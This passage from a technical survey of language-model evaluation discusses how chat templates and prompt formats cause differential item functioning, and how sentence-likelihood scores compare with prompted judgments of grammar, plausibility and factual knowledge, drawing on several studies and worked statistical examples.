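Here s is the score used for matching, and g is 1 for chat and 0 for plain text. β₂ measures uniform DIF, and β₃ measures non-uniform DIF. The researcher fits the equation with and without these terms and tests whether they improve the fit. For the table above, coding the low stratum as 0 and the high one as 1 gives β₂ = −0.98 and β₃ = 0.

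Swapping the two formats' results in the high stratum makes chat hurt weak models and help strong ones. The Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio becomes exactly 1, which suggests no effect, but the regression detects the reversal, with β₃ = 1.96.

### Anchor items

Both tests need a measure of ability that the format does not distort. Researchers try to get one from anchor items, which they assume to be free of DIF. The simplest choice is to use every item as an anchor, but items with DIF then distort the measure. Suppose 4 of 10 equally discriminating questions lose 1 unit of log-odds in chat. Matching models on their average log-odds removes the average loss of 0.4, so the four affected questions appear to lose only 0.6 and the six unaffected ones appear to gain 0.4.

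Purification is the standard remedy. The researcher drops the items with the most DIF from the anchors, recalculates each model's matching score, retests all the items, and repeats until the set of anchors stops changing. In this example, dropping the four affected questions leaves six valid anchors, and the estimates are then correct.

Purification fails when most items have DIF. If 8 of the 10 questions lose 1 unit, the average loss is 0.8, so those eight appear to lose 0.2 while the two unaffected questions appear to gain 0.8. Purification then drops the two unaffected questions from the anchor set, and the result is that chat appears to have made them easier. Prompt formats could plausibly cause this problem, since a habit like restating the question before answering could affect almost every item. More rounds of purification would not help, because the procedure selects its anchors using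 the same responses it tests.

### The same models in both formats

The worked example used separate sets of models because the Mantel–Haenszel test treats every response as coming from a different respondent. In practice, a researcher can run every model in both formats. A model's two responses to an item are then related, since a model that answers correctly in one format will often do so in the other, so the analysis has to compare each model's responses across the two formats.

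Suppose 100 models answer a question in both formats. Of these, 35 are right both times, 25 are right only in plain text, 5 are right only in chat, and 35 are wrong both times. The totals are 60 right in plain text and 40 in chat, as in the table above. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no data, uses only the 30 models whose result changed. Its chi-square is (25 − 5)²/30 = 13.3, while a test that wrongly treated the 200 responses as independent would give 8.0. The paired odds ratio is 25/5 = 5. It is larger than the earlier 2.67 partly because it holds each model's ability fixed, whereas a stratum mixes models of somewhat different ability. The ETS cutoffs therefore do not apply to the paired ratio.

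Pairing also removes a problem with matching. If the chat format lowers a model's total score, the same model could fall in the high stratum in plain text and the low stratum in chat. Matching would then compare it with other models instead of with itself.

Probability readouts make the paired analysis simple. For each model and item, the researcher subtracts the plain-text log-odds from the chat log-odds. Averaging these differences over models gives the item's format shift, and the difference between that shift and the anchors' average shift measures uniform DIF. Unlike a test on separate sets of models, this analysis can also detect a shift shared by all items, because each model's knowledge is the same in both formats.

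### Fitting probabilities instead of right and wrong answers

Ordinary IRT models take right-or-wrong responses. Takayama and Shimizu also fit the two-parameter model to their fractional marks, the correct option's share of the probability. If the model predicts μ and the readout is q, the item adds

$$-\left[\, q \log \mu + (1-q) \log(1-\mu) \,\right]$$

to the quantity that the fit minimises. For right-or-wrong responses, q is 1 or 0 and this is the usual formula. In both cases the fit depends on the difference q − μ. If μ is 0.7, a readout of 0.8 pulls the prediction up with a residual of 0.1, and a right answer pulls it up with a residual of 0.3. The method only needs μ to be the correct average response, and makes no assumption about how probabilities scatter around it. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) takes a different approach, Beta-IRT, which describes that scatter with a beta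 distribution.

This lets Takayama and Shimizu put models with and without available probabilities on one scale. They assume that both types of response have the same expected value for a given ability and item. That would hold if a right-or-wrong answer were a random draw from the same distribution as the readout. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 0.6 would then be right 60% of the time. But if software always picks the most probable option, the same model's expected score is 1 instead of 0.6. Takayama and Shimizu acknowledge this, and add that using the same item parameters for all models assumes measurement invariance.

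When the assumption holds, probabilities provide more information per model than right-or-wrong answers. One simulation started with 100 models that had only right-or-wrong answers. Adding 50 models with probabilities gave slightly more precise item estimates than adding another 100 models with right-or-wrong answers. The size of this advantage depends on the assumed variation in the probabilities.

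They then applied the method to the 14,042 questions of MMLU. They used probabilities for 6,465 models from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard and right-or-wrong answers for 57 models from Stanford's HELM project. Another 22 models appeared in both sources. The researchers fitted each of MMLU's 57 subjects separately, on a scale where the leaderboard models' abilities have a standard deviation of 1.

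The 22 shared models tended to get higher ability estimates from HELM's answers than from the leaderboard's probabilities. Takayama and Shimizu plot the shifts but don't state their average size. The typical standard error of an ability estimate was 0.126 from probabilities, 0.502 from right-or-wrong answers and 0.175 from both together. Adding the HELM data to the probabilities made the estimates less precise because the method gives a noisy response as much weight as a precise one.

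Much of the upward shift seems to come from the scoring. When the researchers marked the leaderboard's most probable option right or wrong, average accuracy came much closer to HELM's. But the remaining differences varied in size and direction across models and subjects, so no single correction would align the two sources. The comparison shows that two common ways of scoring MMLU give different estimates of ability. It does not isolate the effect of format, because the prompts also differed and the copies of a model on the two sites may not have been identical.

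Many of the items would also be hard to test for DIF. In the fit, 3,697 of the 14,042 items had a discrimination of zero, so success on them did not rise with ability. Difficulty is the negative of the intercept divided by the discrimination, so it is undefined for these items and can take extreme values for items with discriminations near zero. For such items, comparing intercepts between formats is safer than comparing difficulties.

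### DIF between languages, families and training stages

The study closest to a DIF test across formats compares languages rather than formats. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave 102 instruction-tuned models the same 250 maths problems in 11 languages, and 103 models the same 400 MMLU questions in 7. They used the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking varied least across languages as anchors, then tested whether each remaining item was harder or easier than in English by more than the anchors would predict.

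On average across languages, 48.3% of the tested maths items and 31.8% of the tested MMLU items had significant DIF. The average shift was 1.14 log-odds in maths and 1.50 in MMLU. The share of tested MMLU items with DIF ranged from 21% in Spanish to 69% in Swahili. These percentages exclude the anchors. If the 63 maths anchors are stable, about 36% of all 250 maths problems have DIF on average.

Dhar and colleagues tested only for differences in difficulty, but their results also give some evidence of non-uniform DIF. Discrimination estimates correlated at only about 0.10 between languages, compared with about 0.61 between two random halves of the models in one language, and noise alone would not produce such a gap. They could not test for non-uniform DIF item by item because they found no set of items with stable discrimination to use as anchors.

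The study shows that the same items can be harder for the same models in one presentation than in another. We can't use it to estimate the size of a chat template's effect, because translation can change a question's meaning and the researchers scored written answers instead of probabilities. They also fitted each language's data separately, so their analysis didn't use the fact that the same models answered in each language.

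Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, looked for DIF between families of models such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma. They predicted each response from several abilities, without using the family labels, then estimated how far each family departed from the prediction on each item. After three rounds of purification, they kept half the benchmark as a low-DIF set with the same mix of subjects and easiness as the whole. To avoid testing on the data used to choose the items, they split the models by the account that had uploaded them, selected the items using one half, and evaluated the other half on those items.

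Rankings on the full benchmark and on the low-DIF half agreed closely, with rank correlations between 0.900 and 0.948, but they agreed less on the order of models with similar scores. The table shows results for pairs of models from different families whose full-benchmark scores were within one percentage point of each other. The last column gives the median for random halves with the same mix of items.

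| Benchmark | Close pairs | Reversed on low-DIF items | Reversed on random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% |

In four of the five benchmarks, choosing items by DIF reversed the order of far more pairs of models than choosing them at random. Close pairs within a family reversed about 10 points more often than expected by chance, so differences between families don't explain all of the excess. For pairs from different families, the excess was 6.7 to 18.0 points larger. No family gained consistently across benchmarks. Zheng and Yang conclude that a lead of less than one point should come with evidence that it survives a change of items. The same caution applies to a small gap between a base model and its tuned version,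 though Zheng and Yang grouped models by family, not by format.

*SkillEval* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The researchers used a language model to label the skills that 9,523 benchmark questions require, grouped the labels into 100 skills, and estimated how well each of 3,811 models had mastered each skill on a scale from 0 to 1. The models included 81 pairs of a base model and its tuned version.

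Tuned models scored more than 0.01 higher on 38 skills and more than 0.01 lower on 36. After correction for testing 100 skills, 14 differences were significant: 11 gains, and 3 losses of at most 0.06. Most of the gains were on instruction-following skills. The average gain was 0.126 on skills that come mainly from IFEval, which tests whether models obey instructions such as a word limit.

Pairing the models is a strength because each base model serves as the control for its own tuned version. But the method gives every question the same parameters for base and tuned models. If tuning made a question easier only because its wording resembled a chat request, the improvement would appear in the analysis as greater mastery of a skill. Arda and colleagues caution that their comparison does not isolate the causal effect of instruction tuning. The comparison also does not vary the prompt format.

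### Why real abilities can look like DIF

DIF tests usually match respondents on a single ability. If the items measure several abilities, groups with different strengths will show DIF even when nothing is wrong with the items. Suppose eight questions have log-odds that depend only on arithmetic, and two others have log-odds that depend on arithmetic plus instruction-following. Tuned models are 2 units better at following instructions. Matching tuned and base models on their average log-odds over all ten questions pairs each tuned model with a base model that is 0.4 units better at arithmetic. The eight arithmetic questions then look 0.4 units harder for tuned models, and the other two look 1.6 units easier.

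Whether this is bias depends on which construct the researcher meant to measure, and no statistic can determine that. In a test of pure arithmetic, the extra skill gives tuned models an advantage unrelated to arithmetic on two questions. A test of how well models solve problems in practice might include that skill on purpose.

Adjusting for more abilities reduces the problem. Zheng and Yang chose the number of dimensions for each benchmark by predictive accuracy on new data, which gave 8 for WinoGrande and 128 for MMLU. Item differences between families remained, and they replicated across separate halves of the models. When Zheng and Yang fitted the abilities with a different method, the excess reversals shrank to between 7.5 and 23.1 points in the same four benchmarks. They do not claim to have removed every difference in capability.

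Adjusting for too many dimensions carries the opposite risk of hiding format effects. A flexible statistical model can treat method variance, such as a preference for the letter A, as another dimension, and the researcher then finds no DIF. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) lists formatting artifacts among the irrelevant influences that a factor analysis of item responses can expose. But a researcher still has to work out whether a dimension is a skill or an artifact, for example by checking whether it disappears after reordering the options.

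### Few models and no clear population

Human testing programmes can draw on thousands of candidates, while many studies of language models have only a few dozen models and far more items. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated this situation under 18,000 conditions based on six benchmarks and compared four ways of estimating IRT models. The classical methods could become too slow for large benchmarks, and the faster ones could give unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few models or their abilities were not normally distributed. DIF tests need these item estimates separately for each format.

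With few language models, an item can also separate the strong from the weak perfectly. The best-fitting discrimination is then infinite, and the software's estimate depends on its settings. One-parameter item response models avoid this by fixing the discrimination, but that assumes there is no non-uniform DIF.

The number of models also overstates the evidence, because many leaderboard entries are variants of a few base models and make similar mistakes. If 200 models come from 10 base models, 20 from each, and responses from the same base correlate at 0.3, the usual formula implies that they provide as much information about an average as 200/(1 + 19 × 0.3), or about 30, independent models. Zheng and Yang address this by keeping at most five models per family from any one uploader when they estimate DIF, and one per family when they compare rankings.

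It is less clear what population any set of models represents. A study of adult literacy can sample from the adults of a country, but nobody has a list of all language models, and it is not obvious which models such a list should include. Takayama and Shimizu describe their 6,544 models as a nonrandom selection from a changing population. Dhar and colleagues used only instruction-tuned models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, so their anchors might not work for base models or much larger models.

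The choice of models also affects what "ability" means. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that when models vary greatly in size, the ability that factor analysis extracts is largely a proxy for parameter count. Matching models on that ability would amount to matching them on size. Kearns's alternative statistical model lets size influence capabilities while keeping the two separate.

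Item parameters also depend on the population of models. Takayama and Shimizu found that 121 of 270 high-school mathematics questions had a discrimination of zero, but they analyzed a particular set of leaderboard models, and the same questions might well discriminate among stronger ones. A format effect on such a question could be undetectable in one population and large in another. Repeating the analysis on altered sets of models is a partial check. Zheng and Yang did this nine times, for instance leaving out each model family in turn, and the excess reversals in their four benchmarks persisted every time.

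A researcher can study many format effects without generalising over models. To find out whether a chat template changes the scores of one base model and its tuned version, the researcher can treat those two models as fixed and the test questions as a sample. The conclusion then covers similar questions for those two models, which may be all the researcher needs.

### Is equal ability defined across formats?

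DIF compares respondents of equal ability, but the format may itself change how well a model performs. Similarly, Dhar and colleagues call matching on ability "ill-defined" in their setting because the language of a test affects overall performance. They use anchors to get around the problem.

The objection is weak when the same weights answer in both formats and the construct is stored knowledge. But if ability means performance in a particular format, a model may have two abilities. We can then make only relative claims, such as that the chat format raises the difficulty of one question more than that of the anchors.

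Comparing a base model with its tuned version is even harder, because tuning may change the model's knowledge. Anchor items can show which items depart from a general rise in log-odds, but not what caused the rise.

### A crossed design

A better experiment would vary the weights, the format and the readout separately. Each base model and its tuned version would answer the same items in both plain text and a chat template, and the researcher would score every answer by two readouts, such as the option letter and the full answer string. That gives eight scores per item for each pair of models.

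Four of those cells, with one readout, already show why the usual comparison is ambiguous. These are invented average log-odds for the correct answer:

| | Plain text | Chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Tuned weights | 1.5 | 2.0 |

Researchers usually compare the base model in plain text with the tuned model in chat format, which gives a gain of 1.0. Changing the weights first and then the format attributes 0.5 of this gain to tuning and 0.5 to the chat format. Changing the format first attributes −0.8 to the chat format and 1.8 to tuning. Both splits are correct, because the effect of the chat format depends on the weights. It is 0.5 on the tuned model and −0.8 on the base model, so the interaction is 1.3.

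A model for the full experiment could describe the log-odds y for item i, from pair m with weights w, in format f with readout r, as

$$y_{mwfri} = a_i\theta_{mw} - d_i + \gamma_{mwfr} + u_{iw} + v_{if} + z_{ir} + h_{iwf} + \varepsilon_{mwfri}$$

The first two terms are the weights' ability and the item's intercept. The term γ is the general shift that a format and readout produce for one set of weights. The researcher fixes it at zero for one reference combination, such as plain text with option letters. The remaining terms are item-specific deviations: u for the weights, v for the format, z for the readout, and h for a format effect that differs between base and tuned weights. Each averages zero over the anchors. A full analysis would also let the format effect on an item depend on the readout, and would include random effects for each model's deviations on an item.

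The spread of v across items measures how much uniform DIF the format causes. If its standard deviation is 0.1 log-odds, a single correction for the whole benchmark may be enough, but if it is 1, the researcher needs to know which items shifted. Letting the discrimination a differ between formats would test for non-uniform DIF, but this takes many more models. With only a few pairs, a more realistic approach is to give all items the same discrimination and estimate the spread of the shifts.

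Some existing studies cover part of this design. *RBCorr* (2026) tests six pairs of base and tuned models with three prompts: the question alone, the question with a one-line instruction, and the question with an instruction and two worked examples. This crosses weights with prompts, but the prompts differ in their instructions and examples rather than their template. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) gives base and tuned models the same prompt, then reruns 21 tuned models in their own templates. This covers every cell of the table except base weights in chat format. The second run also turned the passages into questions and answers, so the wording changed along with the template.

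The missing cell, the base model in chat format, is difficult to interpret. A base model has usually had little or no training on the special tokens in its tuned version's template. If its score drops in chat format, the drop shows that the input was unfamiliar and is a poor guide to what the model knows. The answer mass in this cell may also be very low.

Worked examples inside the template can help a base model infer what to do. *ListQA* (2026) gives base models such examples in a minimal chat template, because without them a wrong answer could mean either that the model lacks the knowledge or that it didn't understand the requested format. But it tests the tuned models without examples, so the base and tuned models differ in their prompts as well as their training. A crossed design should give both the same examples.

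Examples don't always make a base model use a format. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), three worked examples raised the accuracy of the base version of Gemma-2-9B by 20 to 54 percentage points, depending on the source of the questions, but at most 22% of its responses followed the numbered steps the experiment required. These were written responses, but a readout at a fixed position could have the same problem if the model is unlikely to put its answer there.

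A more neutral option is to add a third format that both models can read, with ordinary words such as "Question:" and "Answer:" in place of special tokens. The researcher can compare the two models in that format and measure the effect of the real template on the tuned model alone. This does not show how the template would affect a base model that understood it, because teaching the base model the template would require more training, which would change the model.

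## Sentence likelihood compared with prompted judgments

A researcher can test whether a model has learned a rule of English grammar by comparing the probabilities it gives a correct and an incorrect sentence, or by asking it which sentence is better. If both methods measure the same grammatical knowledge, they should broadly agree about which rules the model has learned. Hu and Levy tested this in 2023, and much of the later work starts from their results. They call the first method direct measurement and the second metalinguistic prompting. Both are probability readouts, because Hu and Levy also used probabilities to determine the model's answers to the prompts.

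Hu and Levy used four tasks. In word prediction, the model supplied the last word of a sentence. In word comparison, it chose between a plausible and an implausible ending, such as "arrow" or "interview" after "The archer released the". The other two tasks used 735 pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, with one sentence per prompt in one task and both sentences of a pair in the other. They tried three prompts per task on six models, three from Google's Flan-T5 family and three from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series.

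Direct measurement nearly always did at least as well as the prompts. For every model that scored above chance, prompts that showed both sentences gave higher accuracy than prompts about a single sentence.

Hu and Levy also checked whether the methods agreed item by item. For each pair, they took the difference in log-probability between the good and the bad option under each method, then correlated these differences across methods. The correlations generally fell as the prompts moved away from plain word prediction. For example, a prompt that ends with the unfinished sentence is closer to direct measurement than one that quotes the sentence, asks a question and ends with "Answer:".

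These correlations are evidence about configural invariance, meaning whether the scores reflect the same construct at all. They aren't conclusive, because extra noise in the longer prompts would also lower them.

Hu and Levy suggest treating a model's string probabilities as its competence and its answers to prompts as its performance, a distinction linguists draw between what speakers know and what they manage to do. The linguist Roni Katzir rejects this distinction for language models. People can correct a slip if they have more time, but extra time doesn't help a model, because its weights and the preceding text already fix its next-word distribution. Hu and Levy conclude that failing a prompted test is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the knowledge, and this conclusion doesn't depend on whether the distinction applies to models.

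Direct measurement can also underestimate a model. In a preliminary test in Mandarin, GPT-3.5 picked the better sentence 60% of the time by likelihood and 80% of the time when prompted. Hu and Levy tentatively suggest that a model optimised for English needed some Chinese text before the sentence.

### What the probability of a sentence contains

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, give a theory of what likelihood can reveal. They treat every sentence as the result of choosing a message m and then putting it into words, either grammatically (g = 1) or with an error (g = 0):

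$$P(s) = \sum_{m,\,g} P(s \mid m, g)\,P(g \mid m)\,P(m)$$

Suppose errors are rare, each message has one grammatical wording, and an ungrammatical sentence usually comes from the message of its closest grammatical neighbour. Then for a grammatical sentence s and a version s′ with one error,

$$\log P(s) \approx \log P(m), \qquad \log P(s') \approx \log P(m) + \log \varepsilon + \log A$$

Here ε is the small probability of an error, and A is roughly constant. Subtracting one expression from the other cancels the message term and leaves only the penalty for the error. This is the reason for using minimal pairs, the linguistic term for two sentences that differ in a single respect.

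In an invented example, two grammatical sentences with different meanings have log-probabilities of −20 and −40. A grammatical error lowers the log-probability by 8, so their ungrammatical partners score −28 and −48. Likelihood ranks both pairs correctly, but no single cutoff separates the grammatical sentences from the ungrammatical ones, because the ungrammatical sentence at −28 scores higher than the grammatical one at −40.

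In tests by Hu and colleagues, the base models GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B gave the grammatical sentence in English minimal pairs the higher probability about 80% of the time. When the researchers pooled the sentences across pairs, the area under the ROC curve was at most 0.75 with each of five scoring rules. This statistic is the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one, so 0.5 would mean no separation.

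Evelina Leivada and colleagues argue that models differ from humans because a model's probabilities have to be compared across pairs of sentences, while humans can judge a sentence on its own. Hu and colleagues reply that a good model of text should assign a higher probability to "He went to the store" than to "Cordelia went to the store", although both are grammatical. The lack of a probability cutoff between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences therefore doesn't show that a model lacks knowledge of grammar.

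In the factor model, the message gives each sentence its own intercept, which cancels when the two sentences of a minimal pair are compared. The comparison also protects against some effects of format. A chat template might make any isolated sentence about children less expected as a reply, but if it lowers the log probability of both sentences equally, their difference stays the same. For unpaired sentences, the same drop would look like a loss of grammatical knowledge.

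### Plausibility before and after instruction tuning

Plausibility differs because the message is what the researcher wants to measure. "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle" are both grammatical, but the first describes a more typical event. *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (Kauf, Lenci and colleagues, 2024) tested such pairs on the base and instruction-tuned versions of three 7-billion-parameter models. The table gives the share of pairs in which the plausible sentence had the higher likelihood, first for the base model and then for the tuned one.

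| Implausible sentence | Mistral | Falcon | MPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| People swapped ("The boy tutored the nanny") | 0.82, 0.73 | 0.79, 0.74 | 0.71, 0.71 |
| Person and object swapped ("The laptop bought the teacher") | 0.95, 0.93 | 0.97, 0.94 | 0.93, 0.93 |
| Less typical object ("The actor won the battle") | 0.91, 0.93 | 0.92, 0.91 | 0.93, 0.93 |

Only three of the nine differences are statistically significant: Mistral's loss in the top row, Falcon's loss in the middle row and Mistral's gain in the bottom row. The first version of *Comparing Plausibility Estimates in Base and Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models* (2024) stated that tuned models do worse than base models on likelihood. The revision seven months later concludes that tuning generally doesn't change how sensitive likelihood is to plausibility, but sometimes makes it less sensitive. The figures in the table fit the revised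 conclusion better.

Prompting the same models gave very different results. Falcon and MPT performed at chance on every prompt. When asked which of two numbered sentences was more plausible, the base Mistral model had an accuracy of 0.63 on the pairs with swapped people, and the tuned model had 0.84. Tuning therefore raised Mistral's score by 0.21 on this prompt but lowered it by 0.09 when measured by sentence likelihood.

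Much of the loss in likelihood came from sentences in the active voice. In the statistical model that Kauf and colleagues fitted, the base models' advantage on active sentences nearly disappears on passive ones. This looks like differential item functioning (DIF) between base and tuned weights. A loss confined to one voice more likely comes from how the models score sentences than from lost knowledge, since "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy was tutored by the nanny" describe the same event.

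Two likelihood scores for the same sentence can also disagree, depending on which words are scored. In a second experiment, a context sentence made an odd statement reasonable. For example, "The girl had a little beak and a bright yellow tail" makes sense after reading that the girl dressed up as a canary. The researchers checked whether this context raised the statement's probability more than an unhelpful context did. The six models passed on 90–99% of items when only the word "beak" was scored, but on only 76–84% when the whole sentence was scored. Once the unexpected "beak" has appeared, a yellow tail is easier to predict, so the later words partly cancel the effect of "beak".

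### Templates and questions that beat plain likelihood

In *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments*, Ide, Nishida and colleagues (2024) judged prompting more favourably. They compared nine scoring methods on the benchmarks BLiMP (67,000 English minimal pairs) and CLiMP (16,000 Chinese minimal pairs), and found that two performed especially well.

One method reads the sentence's probability inside a plain-text template, which opens with a line such as "The following sentence is grammatically acceptable." Both members of a pair get the same opening line, so its own probability cancels. The other method asks whether the sentence is acceptable and compares the rescaled probability of "Yes" for the two sentences. These are the accuracies on BLiMP, in percent:

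| Model | Plain sentence | Sentence in template | Yes/No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, base | 79.6 | 84.4 | 73.6 |
| Llama-3, tuned | 77.1 | 83.5 | 88.9 |
| Mixtral, base | 82.5 | 84.0 | 84.1 |
| Mixtral, tuned | 82.3 | 83.5 | 84.0 |
| Qwen2, base | 80.4 | 83.9 | 89.0 |
| Qwen2, tuned | 79.7 | 80.1 | 86.8 |

The template improved on the plain sentence for every model in both languages. In English, the gains ranged from 0.4 to 6.4 points. The weights and scored sentences were the same, so the added context must account for these gains. Yes/No questions did better than the plain sentence for five of the six models in English but only one of six in Chinese. For the Yes/No questions, tuned models received their chat templates while base models received plain text, so Llama-3's rise from 73.6% to 88.9% could reflect the weights, the chat template or both.

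How researchers score Yes/No answers can also make prompting look better or worse. Suppose a model's log-odds of "Yes" are 3 for a grammatical sentence and 1 for its ungrammatical partner. Ide and colleagues would count this pair as correct because "Yes" is more probable for the grammatical sentence. Hu and Levy counted an answer as correct only if the model preferred "Yes" for the grammatical sentence or "No" for the ungrammatical one, and they averaged the two success rates. The model would get half credit under that rule because it prefers "Yes" for both sentences. Kauf and colleagues required both answers to be right, so the model would get no credit.

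The model in this example distinguishes the two sentences well but generally favours "Yes". A cutoff at even odds penalises it for that preference, while a comparison within the pair removes the preference, just as it removes the probability of the message. This difference in scoring may explain some of the apparent conflict between Hu and Levy's results and those of Ide and colleagues, although the later study also used newer models. It can't explain Hu and Levy's falling correlations, because they computed those from differences within pairs.

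Ide and colleagues also found that the two best methods have different strengths. For at least five of the six models, Yes/No did better on subject–verb agreement and on binding, the rules about what a pronoun can refer to. The template did better on ellipsis, where a sentence omits repeated words, and on quantifiers such as "all". This is the kind of pattern a DIF test is designed to detect if grammar is a single ability, but if agreement and quantifiers are separate abilities, the two readouts may be weighting them differently.

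Sentence length explains some of the errors. When the acceptable sentence has more tokens than the unacceptable one, the extra tokens tend to lower its total probability, and accuracy with the template falls. Yes/No accuracy hardly depends on the difference in length. But Ide and colleagues found no sign that length explains why the two methods do better on different grammatical phenomena.

Five votes drawn from both methods gave base Qwen2 90.2% accuracy in English, compared with 89.5% for five Yes/No votes and 84.3% for five template votes. Human accuracy is 88.6%. The gain shows that the methods make different mistakes, but this could happen even if both measured the same knowledge with independent errors.

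### Ranking statements and choosing answers

Factual questions allow a similar comparison on a larger scale. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, took 88,910 multiple-choice questions from ten datasets and used the language model gpt-oss-20b to turn every answer option into a statement. For example, the question "What type of water formation is formed by clouds?" becomes "The type of water formation formed by clouds is", followed by one of the options. On a sample of 900 questions, two other language models judged that 99% of the statements preserved the meaning. One of them also judged that the statements for a question shared a sentence structure in 95% of cases.

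The researchers then measured two kinds of accuracy. Accuracy on Perplexity Score (APS) is how often the correct statement has the lowest perplexity when the model is given each statement alone, without the question, the other options or any instructions. Perplexity is e raised to the negative of the length-normalised log-probability, so a low value means that the statement's tokens are probable on average. Accuracy on Prompt Execution (APX) is how often the model writes the correct answer when the prompt contains the question and the list of options. For APX, the researchers used a model's chat template where it had one.

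The study covered 95 base and instruction-tuned models with 0.1 to 104 billion parameters. APS rose slowly with size, then levelled off, and tuning made little difference to it. APX rose steeply, roughly with the logarithm of model size. Small models often did better at ranking statements, while large ones did far better at answering the prompt. Tuning raised APX enough for it to overtake APS in much smaller models, though it did not make APX rise much faster with size. The same general pattern appeared in all ten datasets.

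If model size is a rough proxy for knowledge, these slopes serve as loadings, and the result bears on metric invariance. Knowledge would appear to grow slowly with size when measured by APS and quickly when measured by APX. Either at least one of them measures the growth of knowledge poorly, or they measure different things.

In a control experiment on 51 of the models, Bondielli and colleagues again measured likelihood, but scored each option as a continuation of a prompt that contained the question and all the options. They also gave base and tuned models identical wording. These likelihoods scaled like the written answers, with no significant difference between the slopes (p = 0.58). The divergence between the original likelihoods and the written answers as models grow therefore seems to come from the difference between ranking separate statements and choosing an answer from a list, both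 of which can be done with probabilities.

The control does not show that option likelihoods and written answers are interchangeable. A modest real difference could still produce a non-significant result, and the two accuracies correlated at only 0.54 across models. Even if the slopes were equal, one measure could be consistently higher than the other.

The theory of Hu and colleagues could explain why statement ranking might level off. Statements with different answers express different messages, so their probabilities depend on how often people write those messages as well as on whether they are true. A familiar false statement can therefore be more probable than an obscure true one. Bondielli and colleagues acknowledge this kind of problem, along with surface form competition, and do not present APS as a full measure of a model's knowledge.

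Perplexity adds another distortion because it averages over tokens, which can favour the longer statement. If a wrong answer consists of several easily predicted tokens, its statement can have a lower perplexity than the correct statement with a one-token answer, even if the correct statement has a higher total probability. This affects only some items, so a low APS is hard to interpret as a lack of knowledge.

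### The same words inside a chat template

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of a chat template. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* comes closer, because it kept the scored words the same. In its 192 passages, one character puts an object somewhere and another moves it, sometimes while the first is away. A passage might end "David thinks the wine is in the", and the researchers measured the log-odds of "garage", where David left the wine, against "fridge", where it is now.

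For the 21 tuned models, they repeated the test in each model's own chat template. The user's turn contained the story and the question "Where does David think the wine is?", and the assistant's turn began "David thinks the wine is in the", so the readout came after the same words as before. Average accuracy rose from 59.4% to 62%, a small but statistically significant gain. The highest score of any model, about 74%, came from the plain-text version of the test.

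This result bears on scalar invariance because it concerns a shift in average scores for the same weights. The shift was small, but large changes on individual passages could have cancelled out in the average, and the study compares the two formats only by accuracy. The paper illustrates a version with the template but without the added question, but leaves it out of the comparison. Including it could have separated the effect of the template from that of the question.

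Another weakness of accuracy is that it depends on a cutoff at even odds. Ending a passage with "David thinks the wine is in the" instead of "David looks for the wine in the" made both people and the average model more likely to choose the original location. Such a general shift can change accuracy without changing how well a model tracks beliefs. The study's main test avoids this problem by comparing the log-odds when David saw the move with the log-odds when he didn't. Of the 41 base and tuned models, 14 showed a significant difference in the right direction.

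### One competence or two?

One explanation for the gap is that both methods draw on the same knowledge, but answering a prompt also requires other skills. Hu and colleagues imagine a model that has learned English grammar perfectly but can't say whether a sentence is grammatical, because it has never seen the word "grammatical". *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024), by Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank, develops this idea and reports that the gap shrinks as models become larger and more capable. Hu and Frank attribute this to larger models handling the demands of the task better.

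Later studies confirm that prompting becomes more accurate as models get larger, and that it can overtake likelihood. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested 21 models on grammatical minimal pairs. Likelihood was more accurate for models with fewer than 70 billion parameters, and prompting was more accurate for larger ones. If only prompting placed extra demands on models, its accuracy should rise to match likelihood's but not exceed it.

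The explanation still holds if measuring likelihood also imposes demands. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026) provides good evidence that it does. Pasternak studied emphasis. In reply to "Who did Phil give a book to?", the sentence "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is natural and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is odd. Pasternak measured the probability that 17 instruction-tuned models assigned to each sentence as the assistant's reply inside the chat template.

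Every model assigned the natural sentence a higher likelihood more often than chance, and in the smaller models this measure was more accurate than prompting. But in the larger Gemma 4 models, asking which sentence was better gave much higher accuracy with at least one of two prompt wordings. Pasternak's explanation is that models rarely emphasise words without being asked to, so a likelihood test requires them to predict text they would not normally write, whereas a forced choice includes the emphasis in the prompt.

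To test this, Pasternak replaced capitals, bold type and other usual marks of emphasis with random strings of punctuation. Accuracy fell for both methods, but proportionally more for likelihood, as the explanation predicts. Forced choice was also significantly more accurate than likelihood in more than twice as many comparisons as before. An unfamiliar style can therefore lower likelihood scores, just as an unfamiliar task can lower prompted scores.

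Alternatively, the two methods may measure different quantities. Pasternak compares likelihood to producing language and prompting to understanding it, and doesn't consider either the one true measure of a model's ability. Song and colleagues argue that models' answers to prompts about grammar reflect real knowledge, but that this knowledge is distinct from what the models use to assign probabilities to sentences.

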